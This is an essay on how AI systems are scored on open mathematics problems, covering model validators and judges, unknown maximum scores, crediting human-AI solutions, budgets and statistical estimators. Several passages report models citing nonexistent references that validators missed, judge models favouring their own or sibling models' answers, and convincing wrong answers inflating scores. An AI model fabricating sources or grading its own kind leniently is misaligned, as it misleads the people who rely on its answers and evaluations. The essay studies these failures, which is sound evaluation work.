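Nie and colleagues used a pipeline of this kind on the 500 unsolved questions. The best model, o3-pro, passed on 75 questions (15%), and the older GPT-4o passed on none. At least one model passed on 144 questions. People managed to check 91 of these and confirmed correct answers to 10, six of them in mathematics. A common failure was citing nonexistent references, which the validator did not detect.

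The validator accepted 75 of o3-pro's 500 answers. People checked 46 of those and confirmed 4 as correct, so at least 42 wrong answers were accepted and f was at least 8%. For GPT-4o, f was zero. The rate evidently depends on the model that writes the answers as well as on the validator, probably because a stronger model's mistakes are harder to spot.

A model's score can rise even if the model solves no new questions. Suppose that two versions of a model each solve 2% of the questions, and that the validator accepts 34% of correct answers (s). The older version writes clumsy answers, and the validator accepts 2% of its wrong ones. The newer version writes much more convincingly, and the validator accepts 12% of its wrong ones. The score rises from 2.6% to 12.4%. Most of o3-pro's lead over GPT-4o comes from accepted wrong answers, since at most 33 of o3-pro's 75 accepted answers can be correct,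 even if all the unchecked ones are.

In principle an evaluator could correct for these errors by solving the formula for p:

p = (score − f) / (s − f)

With the o3 pipeline's values, o3-pro's score of 15% gives a true solve rate of 16%. But if f is 14% instead of 11%, the result drops to 5%, and if f is 15% it drops to zero. Nobody knows f that precisely for unsolved questions, so the correction isn't much use at such low scores.

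### Do human reviewers solve the problem?

Validators are the same kind of model as the systems they grade, and may share their blind spots. Nie and colleagues found plenty of evidence for this. With simple prompts, every leading model they tested overrated its own answers, and OpenAI's models also overrated one another's. The rankings changed erratically from one validator to the next, and four of the five systems came first under at least one validator. The o3 pipeline removed most of the favouritism and ranked the systems correctly on the exam questions.

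UQ uses validators only to rule out wrong answers before people look at the rest, which is why it calls them "validators" rather than "judges". Its official ranking counts only answers that people have confirmed. This is a good answer to the charge that validators inflate scores, because once people have checked every accepted answer, f is close to zero even if the validator accepted many wrong ones.

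Human review does not raise s, the share of correct answers that the pipeline accepts, because reviewers see only the answers that pass. The o3 pipeline rejected about two thirds of the correct answers on the exam. If it does the same on unsolved questions, a perfect system would have about 170 confirmed answers out of 500, even with flawless reviewers. The reviewers are also short of time and had not checked 53 of the 144 questions. Those they did check were more likely to have wrong answers, because it is easier to show that an answer is wrong than that it is right. The 10 confirmed questions are therefore a minimum for the number answered correctly.

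Nie and colleagues ran one small test in which people also reviewed answers the validator had rejected. Four models answered 25 questions each. People and the validator agreed on all the answers from three of the models, but all of those answers were wrong, so the agreement shows only that the validator can reject bad answers. Of the 25 answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the validator accepted three and people accepted one, and one correct answer is too few to estimate s.

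### Four judges on the same submissions

*OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses several judges instead of one to grade answers to 82 open problems, 46 in mathematics and 36 in theoretical physics. Seven models attempted each problem, with up to 12 hours per problem and no internet access. Four models then each reviewed every submission independently, for a total of 2,296 reviews. The judges had to identify what the problem required, check the decisive steps and assess the argument as written, without filling in missing parts.

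GPT-6 Astra had the highest average, with 14.0% of the problems judged solved, but the judges disagreed considerably. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted 15 of Astra's solutions, Kimi-K3 accepted 13, and GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max accepted 9 each. Only 8 were accepted by all four. Astra's score is therefore 18% if a solution needs one favourable verdict and 10% if it needs four.

GPT-5.6 Sol, which comes from the same company as Astra, was the most generous judge of Astra's work. It was also by far the strictest with the five models from other companies, accepting 8 of their solutions in total, while the other judges each accepted between 22 and 26. This could be favouritism of the kind that Nie and colleagues measured, or GPT-5.6 Sol may be better at finding errors and Astra may make fewer of them. The verdicts alone can't distinguish between these explanations, since nobody has established which solutions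 are correct.

Unanimity is reassuring only if the judges make different mistakes. If each of four judges accepts a fifth of wrong solutions and their errors are independent, all four will accept a given wrong solution less than 0.2% of the time. If they all accept the same wrong solutions, the rate is still 20%. Programs used to check each other can share mistakes too. In one submission, Kimi-K3 wrote a program for a counting problem and a second program to check it by brute force. The two agreed because both contained the same mistaken convention, which only a test against a separate mathematical identity revealed.

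Li and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between judges doesn't show how often the judges wrongly accept or reject a solution. They recommend that experts review a sample without knowing the judges' verdicts, and that the sample include problems on which the judges rejected every submission. Without those problems, the experts could estimate f but would learn very little about s.

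## What does a score mean when the maximum is unknown?

Even with perfect grading, evaluators have to decide what to divide by. The usual score is the number of solved items divided by the number on the list. If some items are unsolvable, dividing by the reachable maximum is more informative. When a system solves k of N items and u of the N are unsolvable, its share of the reachable maximum is

k / (N − u)

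Nobody knows u for a list of open problems, so an evaluator can only bound this share. Suppose a system solves 27 of the 50 problems on a list, or 54%. If 10% to 40% of the 50 are unsolvable, as Epoch AI estimates for FrontierMath: Open Problems, u is between 5 and 20.

| Unsolvable problems | Reachable maximum | Share solved by the system | Solvable problems left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45 | 60% | 18 |
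| 10 | 40 | 68% | 13 |
| 15 | 35 | 77% | 8 |
| 20 | 30 | 90% | 3 |

The system has therefore solved between 60% and 90% of what can be solved. This uncertainty matters a lot for forecasting the next model's score, because a better model could reach 90% of the list if 18 solvable problems are left, but no model could get past 60% if only 3 are left. It matters much less for comparing systems. If a second system solves 18 problems, the first has solved one and a half times as many, whatever u is.

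These bounds are only as reliable as the estimate of u. Without it, the 27 solutions show only that at most 23 problems are unsolvable, so the share of solvable problems solved could be from 54% to 100%. More solutions narrow the range, whoever finds them. If people and AI systems together had solved 31 of the 50, at most 19 (38%) could be unsolvable, and the upper estimate of 40% would be wrong. A proof that a problem is unsolvable raises the lower end of the range.

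People and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős by late October 2026, so its reachable maximum is between 17 and 68. GPT-6 Astra's official score of 2 is therefore between 3% and 12% of that maximum. Whatever the maximum is, Astra missed at least 15 conjectures that have since turned out to be solvable.

### Counting one problem as one item or three

The maximum reachable score also depends on how evaluators divide problems into items. Erdős problem 508, the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, is to find the smallest number of colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points one unit apart share a colour. The library that supplied most of the statements for FrontierMath Erdős poses it in this form, which leaves nothing to prove or disprove. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore replaced the question with three conjectures: that the number is 5, that it is 6, and that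 it is 7.

At most one of these three conjectures is true, so if the benchmark accepted only proofs, the maximum reachable score on the whole list would be at most 66. The benchmark also accepts disproofs, so all three are solvable as long as the axioms determine their answers.

In October 2026 this stopped being hypothetical. Among the 722 papers that OpenAI posted that month is a proof that five colours are not enough, which appears as result 158 in *OpenAI Math Collection*, a partial catalogue of the release. The result disproves the first conjecture and leaves the other two open. How much it is worth depends on the format:

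| Format | Items | Most that can be solved | Credit for ruling out 5 | Credit for finding the exact number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One question asking for the number | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Three conjectures, proofs only | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Three conjectures, proofs or disproofs | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

With 5 ruled out, the number must be 6 or 7, so proving or disproving either remaining conjecture settles the other. The three items therefore contribute 3 to the reachable maximum if the axioms determine the answer. If they do not, neither remaining conjecture is solvable and the three items contribute 1.

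Items can also be linked less tightly. Seven of the problems in FrontierMath Erdős concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers where no two pairs have the same sum. Adamczewski and Bloom concede that one new insight might solve all seven, though they would find that surprising. Solving all seven this way would raise a system's score by 10 points for what is arguably one discovery.

In an earlier experiment, a proof-search agent attempted all 353 statements about Erdős problems that volunteers and researchers had by then written in Lean, and resolved nine. Those nine statements belong to seven problems, because the Lean library splits some problems into parts and includes variants. Two of the seven problems are still open, because the agent settled only some parts of one and a variant of the other. Whether a third is solved depends on how one reads the word "density". The agent's total is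 nine, seven, five or four, depending on what counts as a solved problem.

Epoch AI marks a problem about breaking a record as solved once a system beats the original record. It plans to keep testing systems against the new record, but not as an official item, because mathematicians will usually have put less work into beating the new record than the original. If every new record counted as another item, the benchmark, like SqueezeBench, would have no maximum score.

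### Why FrontierMath: Open Problems has no percentage scores

Epoch AI's headline chart for this benchmark counts the problems that AI has solved, adding each one once a mathematician has confirmed the solution. Epoch AI does not report percentage scores for individual systems. It retires a problem after an AI system solves it, because a later AI solution would no longer be a discovery. It also removes problems that people solve, as it did with one before the benchmark's release.

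Giving all the credit to the first system that solves a problem is a sensible way to track whether AI is adding to mathematics, but a poor way to compare systems. If two models can each solve the same ten problems, the one that Epoch AI tests first scores ten and the other scores zero.

Retiring solved problems also makes the remaining list look increasingly hard, just as dropping solved conjectures would in FrontierMath Erdős. Suppose 10 of the original 50 problems (20%) are unsolvable. After systems have solved 20 problems, the unsolvable ones make up 10 of the remaining 30 (33%). After 35 solutions, they make up 10 of the remaining 15 (67%).

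When solved problems are removed from a benchmark, a better model can score lower on the current list than its predecessor did on the original one. Suppose the older model solved 20 of the 50 problems, or 40%, and a newer model can solve those 20 and 5 more. Tested only on the 30 that remain, the newer model scores 17%. In his commentary for Epoch AI, Litt expects models to solve a batch of easy problems first, followed by a lull. Models could still be improving during that lull.

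The list also changes for editorial reasons. In March 2026, Epoch AI removed a problem that already had an AI-generated solution because it decided that no solution would be publishable on its own. In July it removed another that it decided, in hindsight, was not notable enough. Both decisions may well be right, but a problem often starts to look minor because someone has found an easy solution. Removing problems for this reason makes the count of AI successes too low.

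Outsiders can't easily work out a success rate themselves either. In June 2026 Epoch AI stopped displaying failed attempts on the website. It has also sold OpenAI access to the verifiers, so OpenAI could make any number of private attempts and report only the ones that worked.

### Solutions by people and AI together

Counting AI solutions requires deciding who solved each problem. At first, Epoch AI credited AI only if it had worked completely autonomously, and otherwise credited people. Two solutions in August 2026 made this rule harder to maintain.

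One problem was to show that a group called M23 describes the symmetries among the roots of some polynomial with rational coefficients. Huang and colleagues solved it with substantial help from AI. One of them said it would be practically impossible to draw a sharp line between the human and AI reasoning, and another wrote that people had made some of the most important decisions. On 11 August, Epoch AI marked the problem as solved by humans.

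The next day it marked the Hadamard matrix of order 668 as solved by AI, although the credit went to three people and Claude. The decision was provisional, subject to revision if people turned out to have contributed significantly to the core ideas. Both labels depended heavily on how the solvers described their own work, which is an unreliable basis for a measurement, though it is hard to think of a better one.

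On 16 September, Epoch AI introduced a third label, "human + AI", for problems where AI was instrumental to the solution but did not work autonomously. It had seen several solutions that people reached by directing AI step by step and that would probably not exist without AI. It relabelled several problems and suggested counting them as AI solutions in any analysis that allows only two categories.

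The choice can change the totals considerably. Suppose AI solves 8 of 50 problems alone and another 4 with people. Under the old rule, the 4 would count as human solutions and be removed from the benchmark, so AI would score 8 of 46, or 17%. Under the new rule, it would score 12 of 50, or 24%. The extra label is an improvement because anyone who disagrees with the suggested grouping can now undo it.

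### Successes without a count of attempts

Epoch AI hopes that its list can serve as "something of a denominator" for AI's contributions to mathematics. Company announcements often don't provide one. Tao (2026) observes in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that most of the public evidence about what AI can do in mathematics did not come from controlled tests. Companies announce their successes but not their failures, and they often leave out how many attempts they made, how much computing they used, how much people helped, and how much of the solution was already in the literature.

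In August 2026, for example, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems where nobody had made progress on the main result for at least a decade. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had tried without success. theHigherGeometer later passed on a rumour that the company had tried about 500, which would make the success rate about 2%. The ten solutions cannot confirm or refute this rumour. Tao had made the same complaint in April, when he told Quanta Magazine in *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that models were achieving "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures".

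Human help is harder to measure than the number of attempts. Adamczewski and Bloom note that the people behind these announcements probably know a lot of mathematics, and that they have not published the prompts and exchanges that led to the results. They may have steered the model towards a promising approach, and outsiders would have no way to tell.

Contamination ranges from reproducing a solution in the training data to combining known techniques in a way that would count as legitimate research if a person did it. Adamczewski and Bloom think it is hard to tell where a given solution falls in this range. They also add to Tao's list the complaint that companies do not test different models on the same problems. A fixed benchmark with a published budget and no human guidance deals with everything on the extended list except contamination, which depends on the choice of problems.

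Tao cites the second round of First Proof as better evidence. It used ten more problems with unpublished solutions, which four AI systems attempted under controlled conditions at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. On seven of the ten, expert referees judged at least one system's solution essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions. Every problem had a solution, so the reachable maximum was 10, and the four systems together covered 70% of it. Results on a list of open problems can't be stated this simply, because the reachable maximum is unknown. First Proof has two disadvantages: ten problems give a standard error of about 14 percentage points, and people had already solved all of them.

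### OpenAI's success rate in October 2026

When OpenAI posted its 722 papers in October, it disclosed that its model had attempted about 4,000 problems, of which the papers cover 372 (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026). That is a success rate of about 9.3%.

The rate depends on what counts as success. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI classes about 63% of the 372 as fully solved and says it solved special cases of another 27%. The full solutions, about 234, make up 5.9% of the problems attempted, and adding the special cases raises the rate to about 8.4%. FrontierMath Erdős gives no credit for special cases, so 5.9% is the fairer figure to compare with Astra's 3% on that benchmark, although the model, problems and budget were all different. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs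 by 10 October, but even if each had been the only result on its problem, the rate for all 372 would fall only to 9.2%.

Unsolvable problems matter less here than in the example of 27 out of 50. If 10% to 40% of the 4,000 were unsolvable, the model would have produced results on 10% to 16% of the rest. The true figure is probably near the lower end, because the 10% to 40% estimate was for problems that require a checkable object, whereas a paper can also prove that no such object exists.

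Leech and colleagues also compare the October rate with a rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement. The two rates come from different selections of problems, so the drop is not evidence that the model became worse. A model that solves 45% of promising problems and 5% of all others would score 45% on a list of only promising problems and 9.3% on a list in which about 11% are promising. A company that picks its own problems can therefore honestly report almost any rate between those two without changing the model.

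The October release only partly answers some of Tao's other complaints. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, which leaves little room for people to steer the work. But according to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results, so outsiders have to trust its account of the rest. One of the most striking results, which confines the zeros in the Riemann hypothesis to a narrower strip than before, did not come from the standard procedure, so the 9.3% is not quite a success rate at one fixed level of effort.

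OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues put this very roughly at $100 to $1,000. That average leaves out failures, and the model produced a result for only about one problem in eleven. If the failures cost as much as the successes, each result took about 32 hours counting failures, or $1,100 to $11,000. For FrontierMath Erdős, Adamczewski and Bloom include the failures and put the cost at roughly $10,000 per solved conjecture.

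### The budget is part of the score

The same model can fail on a problem with one budget and solve it with a larger one. In early September 2026, OpenAI set the internal model that later produced the October results to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes the company's account that the agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem after about 88 hours. Writing and checking the proof in Lean took another 17 hours. TechSpot puts the computing cost in the millions of dollars. A benchmark that allowed three hours of ChatGPT Pro per problem would very likely have recorded a failure.

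FrontierMath Erdős allows $300 and 72 hours of working time per conjecture, but one of Astra's solutions exceeded the spending limit because the testing software underestimated its cost. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices when Adamczewski and Bloom tested it, so their software calculated its costs using GPT-5.6 Sol's prices. Astra's actual prices were about twice as high, so attempts that seemed to have stopped at $300 had used between $545 and $572.

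In that run, Astra's disproof of problem 1, the conjecture from 1931, cost $405. Adamczewski and Bloom did not count it, so the official score is 2 of 68 (2.9%) instead of 3 of 68 (4.4%). If OpenAI had priced Astra like its predecessor, the same work would have scored 4.4%.

Even the corrected score is not quite what a normal run would have produced, because when Astra had spent $300 at its actual prices, its budget tool still showed about $140 left. With an accurate reading, Astra might have finished sooner or dropped an expensive approach. Still, correcting the result afterwards seems better than discarding a run that had cost about $20,000. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved 5 of the 68 conjectures at least once, but those attempts do not count towards the benchmark.

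A budget in dollars also buys more over time as prices fall. If a company halves the price of a model, $300 buys twice as much work, and the score may rise although the model is the same. Epoch AI instead limits each attempt at FrontierMath: Open Problems to one million output tokens. Price cuts do not affect that limit, but it favours models that use fewer tokens for the same reasoning, even if each token costs more.

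The problem also affects benchmarks with answer keys, such as FrontierMath. A commenter on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* complained that, in the benchmark's early days, OpenAI reported a score of 32% for a model that scored 11% in Epoch AI's evaluation. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists possible reasons for such differences. OpenAI may have used better software around the model or more computing time, and it used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290.

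With open problems, it is also easy to mistake a limit set by the budget for the reachable maximum, which is the highest score possible at any cost. If several models stop at 30% with $300 per problem, the other 70% may include unsolvable problems, problems whose solutions would cost $400 to find, and problems that need an idea no current model would have at any budget. Raising the budget can identify some of the problems that were too expensive, but it can't distinguish the other two groups from each other.

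## Can repeated failure show that a problem is impossible?

When strong systems keep failing on the same item, evaluators naturally begin to suspect that it has no solution. Bayes' rule shows how much the suspicion should grow. Let u be the probability, before anyone tries, that the item is unsolvable, and let q be the chance that one attempt succeeds if the item is solvable. An unsolvable item always produces n failures in n attempts. A solvable one does so with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, provided the attempts are independent. After n failures, the probability that the item is unsolvable is therefore

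u / (u + (1 − u)(1 − q)ⁿ)

Suppose u is 25% and q is 20%. Ten failures raise the probability from 25% to about 76%, and thirty raise it above 99%.

But nobody knows q for an open problem, and it surely differs between items. If half of the solvable items have a 20% chance of success per attempt and the other half only 0.1%, ten failures raise the probability that an item is impossible to only 38%. Of the items still unsolved after ten attempts, 56% would be very hard but solvable, and 6% would be ordinary items on which the system was unlucky. The table also includes a worse case, in which this system can never solve half of the solvable items, although some other system could.

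| Failures in a row | All solvable items have q = 20% | Half have 20%, half 0.1% | Half have 20%, half 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 39% | 31% | 31% |
| 10 | 76% | 38% | 38% |
| 100 | over 99% | 42% | 40% |
| 1,000 | over 99% | 64% | 40% |
| 3,000 | over 99% | 93% | 40% |

If some solvable items are out of reach, the probability stops at 40%, however many attempts fail. With the very hard items, failures eventually become convincing, but 3,000 attempts at $300 each would cost $900,000 for a single problem. However many attempts an evaluator can afford, a solvable item could have such a low chance of success that it would be unsurprising if they all failed, so failures alone can't distinguish very hard items from impossible ones.

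Repeated failures can put an upper limit on q, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. After n failures, q is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n) with 95% confidence, which is roughly 3/n when n is large. Epoch AI runs each model four times per problem on FrontierMath: Open Problems, and four failures are compatible with a success chance as high as 53%. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) used at least 16,384 answers per problem from each model, but a success rate below about one in 16,384 would probably still have looked like zero. At $300 per attempt, that many attempts at one conjecture would cost nearly $5 million.

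### Astra's attempts at 68 conjectures

FrontierMath Erdős documents repeated failure on open problems in detail. In the official run, Adamczewski and Bloom allowed one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, and the other four models solved none.

Adamczewski and Bloom then let Astra try again, with larger budgets and some changes to the software around it. Across all its attempts, including the official run, it solved five conjectures at least once:

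| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | 27 and 84 hours |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | 5 to 19 hours |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | 8 to 17 hours |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 | 20 hours |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 | 41 hours |

Only problems 74 and 126, which cost $218 and $247 to solve, count towards the official score. The official run cost roughly $20,000, and all the attempts together cost over $220,000. Astra had already disproved problem 1 in the official run, though over budget, so the additional $200,000 or so resolved only two more conjectures, 548 and 571. Some of that money went on solving problems 1, 74 and 126 again.

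Astra never solved 63 of the conjectures. It attempted 56 of them two to five times each, for a total of 172 failed attempts. The other seven seem to have had only one completed attempt each.

An average of three failures per conjecture is very weak evidence that any of the 56 is impossible. Astra solved problems 548 and 571 in one of three attempts each, and a conjecture with that success rate would remain unsolved after three attempts 30% of the time. The starting probability of impossibility is also low, because the benchmark accepts disproofs, so a conjecture is unsolvable only if Lean's axioms can neither prove nor disprove it. Suppose that probability is 2%. Three failures raise it to about 6% if Astra's chance of solving a solvable conjecture is one third per attempt, and leave it at about 2% if that chance is only 2%. The 172 failures are mainly evidence that the conjectures are hard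 for Astra at these budgets.

Astra failed in two of its three attempts at Problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962, even though the proof it found in the other attempt is one that Adamczewski and Bloom call "surprisingly short and elegant". The conjecture says that a network of points joined by lines must contain every tree (a branching network without loops) of a given size if it has enough lines. The proof takes every ordering of the points and counts how often the first point has a line to a later one. If the network lacks some tree of the given size, this count has an upper limit, and a network with enough lines exceeds it.

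Problem 126 looks quite different. It asks how many primes must divide at least one sum of two numbers from a set of n. Paul Erdős and Paul Turán proved in 1934 that this number grows at least as fast as log n, and Astra improved the bound to √n. Astra's four proofs appear to use three different arguments, so its success was not just a lucky discovery of one argument. A conjecture that can be proved in several ways has a higher q than one with a single proof that is hard to find, even if the proofs of both are short.

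### Estimating how many more Astra could solve

Ecologists have a related problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from the ones they have seen. If they keep seeing the same few species, they have probably found most of them. If they have seen many species only once, they have probably missed a lot. The Chao1 estimator, named after the statistician Anne Chao, turns this into a formula. With S species seen so far, f₁ of them exactly once and f₂ exactly twice, the estimated total is

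S + f₁² / (2f₂)

If all N species turn up at random at the same average rate λ, the expected number never seen is Ne^(−λ), the number seen once is Nλe^(−λ), and the number seen twice is Nλ²e^(−λ)/2. The formula divides the square of the number seen once by twice the number seen twice, which gives Ne^(−λ), the number never seen. When some species are rarer than others, the formula tends to give too low a total, so statisticians treat it as a lower bound.

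People have also used the estimator outside ecology. *Knowing when to stop* (2025) applies it to catalogues of Gregorian chant, to estimate how many chants the cataloguers have yet to find, and *The Rest is Silence* (2025) describes its use for other musical material. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) applied it to prompts in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*. They collected short instructions that improve a language model's performance on a task, and used the overlap between searches to estimate how many they had missed.

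When Chao1 is applied to Astra, a "species" is a conjecture that Astra can solve, and a "sighting" is a successful attempt. Astra solved five conjectures, two of them exactly once (548 and 571, so f₁ = 2) and one exactly twice (problem 1, so f₂ = 1). The Chao1 estimate is therefore 5 + 2²/(2 × 1) = 7 solvable conjectures. The bias-corrected version, which Spangher and colleagues use, replaces the added term with f₁(f₁ − 1)/(2(f₂ + 1)), which is 0.5 here, for a total of 5.5.

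Both versions assume that every success comes from the same process, that attempts are independent, and that each conjecture gets the same number of tries. Astra's attempts meet none of these conditions very well:

- **Number of tries.** Problem 74 had six attempts, most unsolved conjectures had about three, and some apparently had one. Someone who searches one corner of a forest six times and another corner once will see the same species more often in the first corner, even if they are equally common in both.
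- **Budget.** The disproof of problem 1 for $1,384 could not have happened in an official attempt, so the chance of success was not the same each time.
- **Sample size.** If one of the two successes on problem 1 had been a failure, f₁ would be 3 and f₂ would be 0. The basic formula would divide by zero, and the corrected one would give 8. If a second attempt at problem 548 had succeeded, the corrected formula would give exactly 5.

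Another version of the method predicts how many new species the next expedition will find, rather than how many exist. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (2026) compares methods for both and finds that an estimator of the total can predict a short extension poorly. For an expedition as long as all the previous ones combined, the classical prediction is f₁ − f₂ + f₃ − f₄ + …. Astra solved problem 126 four times and problem 74 six times, so this comes to 2 − 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 new conjectures, which is impossible. Statisticians smooth the formula to reduce such swings, and *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses a smoothed version to estimate how many theorems a language model has learned but not yet mentioned, but five solved conjectures are too few for any smoothed version to be very informative here.

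### What happened by the end of October

By 29 October 2026, the list of solutions for Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark had grown to cover 17 of the 68 conjectures, including Astra's five. That is more than twice the Chao1 estimate of 7 and three times the corrected estimate of 5.5. Astra had tried at most seven of the 12 additional conjectures only once, so it had failed two or more times on at least five conjectures that were then solved within two months.

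This doesn't refute Chao1, which gives only a lower bound. It also estimates how many conjectures Astra could solve under roughly the same conditions, but many of the new solutions came from a different, unreleased model and were published in OpenAI's October release. Spangher and colleagues note the same limit on their own estimates, which cover what their sampling has not yet found, not what no sampling could find. Even with equal budgets and hundreds of attempts, a better estimate for Astra would still have applied only to Astra.

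Extra computing was probably not the main reason for the new solutions. Leech and colleagues roughly estimate that each of OpenAI's successes cost about as much as one of Astra's attempts, although the two sets of attempts followed different rules. Astra failed 172 times on the 56 conjectures, and using a different model seems to have helped more than another round of attempts would have.

Once somebody has solved a conjecture, a model's failure on it is evidence about that model's ability. Epoch AI suggests that a later model that fails on a problem an earlier one solved is presumably weaker at mathematics. That makes sense for problem 74, which Astra solved in all six attempts. But Astra failed in two of its three attempts at problem 548, so one failure there by a successor would be very weak evidence that the successor is worse.

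### Success curves over repeated attempts

Evaluators can track how coverage, the share of problems solved at least once, grows as a system makes more attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability q, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − q)^k. Researchers call the average of this chance across a benchmark pass@k. If pass@k levels off as k grows, the level it reaches looks like an estimate of the maximum reachable coverage.

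In October 2025, Epoch AI drew such a curve for GPT-5 on 290 FrontierMath problems. One run solved 29% of them, and pooling 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 runs raised the share to 35%, 39%, 43%, 45% and 46%. Each doubling added about one percentage point less than the one before. If that pattern continued, the next doubling would add half a point and the curve would then stop rising, so Epoch AI guessed a limit somewhat below 50%.

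Other systems had already gone past that limit. GPT-5 solved 134 problems in its 32 runs, but all the systems together had solved 165, or 57%. ChatGPT Agent, which could search the web, had solved 14 problems that no other system had. GPT-5's curve was levelling off at the number of problems GPT-5 could solve, and other systems of the same period could solve at least 20 or so more.

Epoch AI also tested whether more attempts would show that more problems were solvable. It picked ten problems that no run had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each, for a total of 132 per problem. Every attempt failed. As Epoch AI acknowledges, the experiment can't distinguish a zero chance of success from a small one. For example, if a problem has ten steps and GPT-5 gets each step right half the time, its chance of a complete solution is (1/2)^10, or about one in a thousand. GPT-5 would then need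 about 709 attempts to have a 50% chance of solving the problem at least once.

If all ten problems had been of this kind, the chance of failing every attempt would still have been more than a quarter. Epoch AI later corrected or removed 128 problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), and some of the ten may have been among them. A problem with a wrong answer key can produce the same record of failures as a very hard one.

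A curve can also appear to level off when it is still rising very slowly. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, improved on simple extrapolation by modelling how success chances vary between problems. They assume that the chances follow a beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, α and β. They fit it to the number of successes on each problem and use it to calculate pass@k for any k. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that under this distribution, for large k, the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts shrinks roughly in proportion to k^(−α), so the speed depends on how many problems have success chances close to zero.

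Kazdan and colleagues tested the method on sets of 100 to 200 problems, with 10,000 recorded attempts at each problem. From a small part of these records, it predicted the rest more accurately than earlier methods did. But a beta distribution gives every problem a chance of being solved above zero, so the predicted curve eventually reaches 100% and the method cannot be used to identify unsolvable problems. It also treats every attempt as independent, so it does not apply to systems that learn from their earlier failures, as a mathematician would.

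### Models with a group that never succeeds

The obvious remedy is a zero-inflated model, which explains an excess of zeros by adding a separate group that can only produce zeros. Here, a share z of the items would have a success chance of exactly zero, and the chances for the rest would follow some distribution. The best-fitting z would estimate the share of items that the system cannot solve.

Astra's record shows why this is hard. As a rough exercise, treat all of its attempts as equal, and assume that the 56 conjectures with repeated failures had exactly three attempts each and the other seven unsolved ones had one. Two very different models then fit almost equally well:

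| | Beta distribution, no impossible items | Zero-inflated, other chances spread evenly from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best fit | α ≈ 0.02, β ≈ 0.4 | z ≈ 90% |
| Conjectures that Astra could ever solve | 68 | About 7 |
| Expected number solved after 3 attempts at each | 5 to 6 | About 5 |
| After 100 attempts at each | About 11 | About 7 |
| After 1,000 attempts at each | About 14 | About 7 |

The results are less than twice as probable under the beta distribution as under the zero-inflated model, which is too small a difference to choose between them. The beta distribution implies that Astra could eventually solve all 68 conjectures, while the zero-inflated model implies that it could solve only about a tenth of them. Their predictions differ clearly only after about a hundred attempts per conjecture, which would cost $2 million at $300 per attempt. Even if the beta distribution is correct,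 Astra would be unlikely to solve all 68 in practice, because with α near 0.02, halving the share of unsolved conjectures would take trillions of times as many attempts.

The zero-inflated model puts 61 conjectures in the group that Astra never solves. At least ten of those had solutions by the end of October, since 17 conjectures were solved and the model puts only about 7 outside that group. The estimate may describe Astra well, but it can't distinguish a conjecture that Astra will never solve from one that nobody will.

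### Treating unfinished attempts as unfinished

Counting failed attempts also ignores how they ended. A patient who is still healthy when a five-year medical study ends could fall ill later, so statisticians describe the patient's record as censored at five years. Likewise, an AI attempt that runs out of money might have succeeded with a little more. All 66 of Astra's unsuccessful attempts in the official run are censored, because they ended when they reached the spending limit and not because Astra gave up or finished with a wrong answer.

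Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, apply this idea to language models answering competition mathematics problems. In one example, the small model Qwen3-8B attempted the same question three times. It gave the right answer after 1,478 tokens and a wrong one after 3,032, and the third time it was still calculating when it reached the limit of 4,096. They estimate the chances that an answer will be right, wrong or unfinished at each token budget, then combine these chances with the beta-binomial method of Kazdan and colleagues to predict success over up to ten attempts.

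This is a better use of the data than recording all unfinished answers as wrong, especially when the budget changes between attempts. But Jiang and colleagues' predictions stop at the largest budget they observed, and an evaluator working with an open problem needs to know what would happen at larger budgets.

Survival models with a "never" group try to go further. Medical statisticians call them cure models, because they developed them for diseases from which some patients recover completely and never relapse. *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (2026) gives the standard form:

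S(t) = (1 − p) + p·S_u(t)

In medicine, S(t) is the share of patients who have not relapsed by time t, S_u(t) is the same share among uncured patients, and 1 − p is the share of patients who are cured. For a benchmark, t could be the money spent on each problem. S(t) would then be the share of problems still unsolved, and 1 − p the share that the system will never solve. As spending grows, S_u(t) falls to zero, so S(t) levels off at 1 − p.

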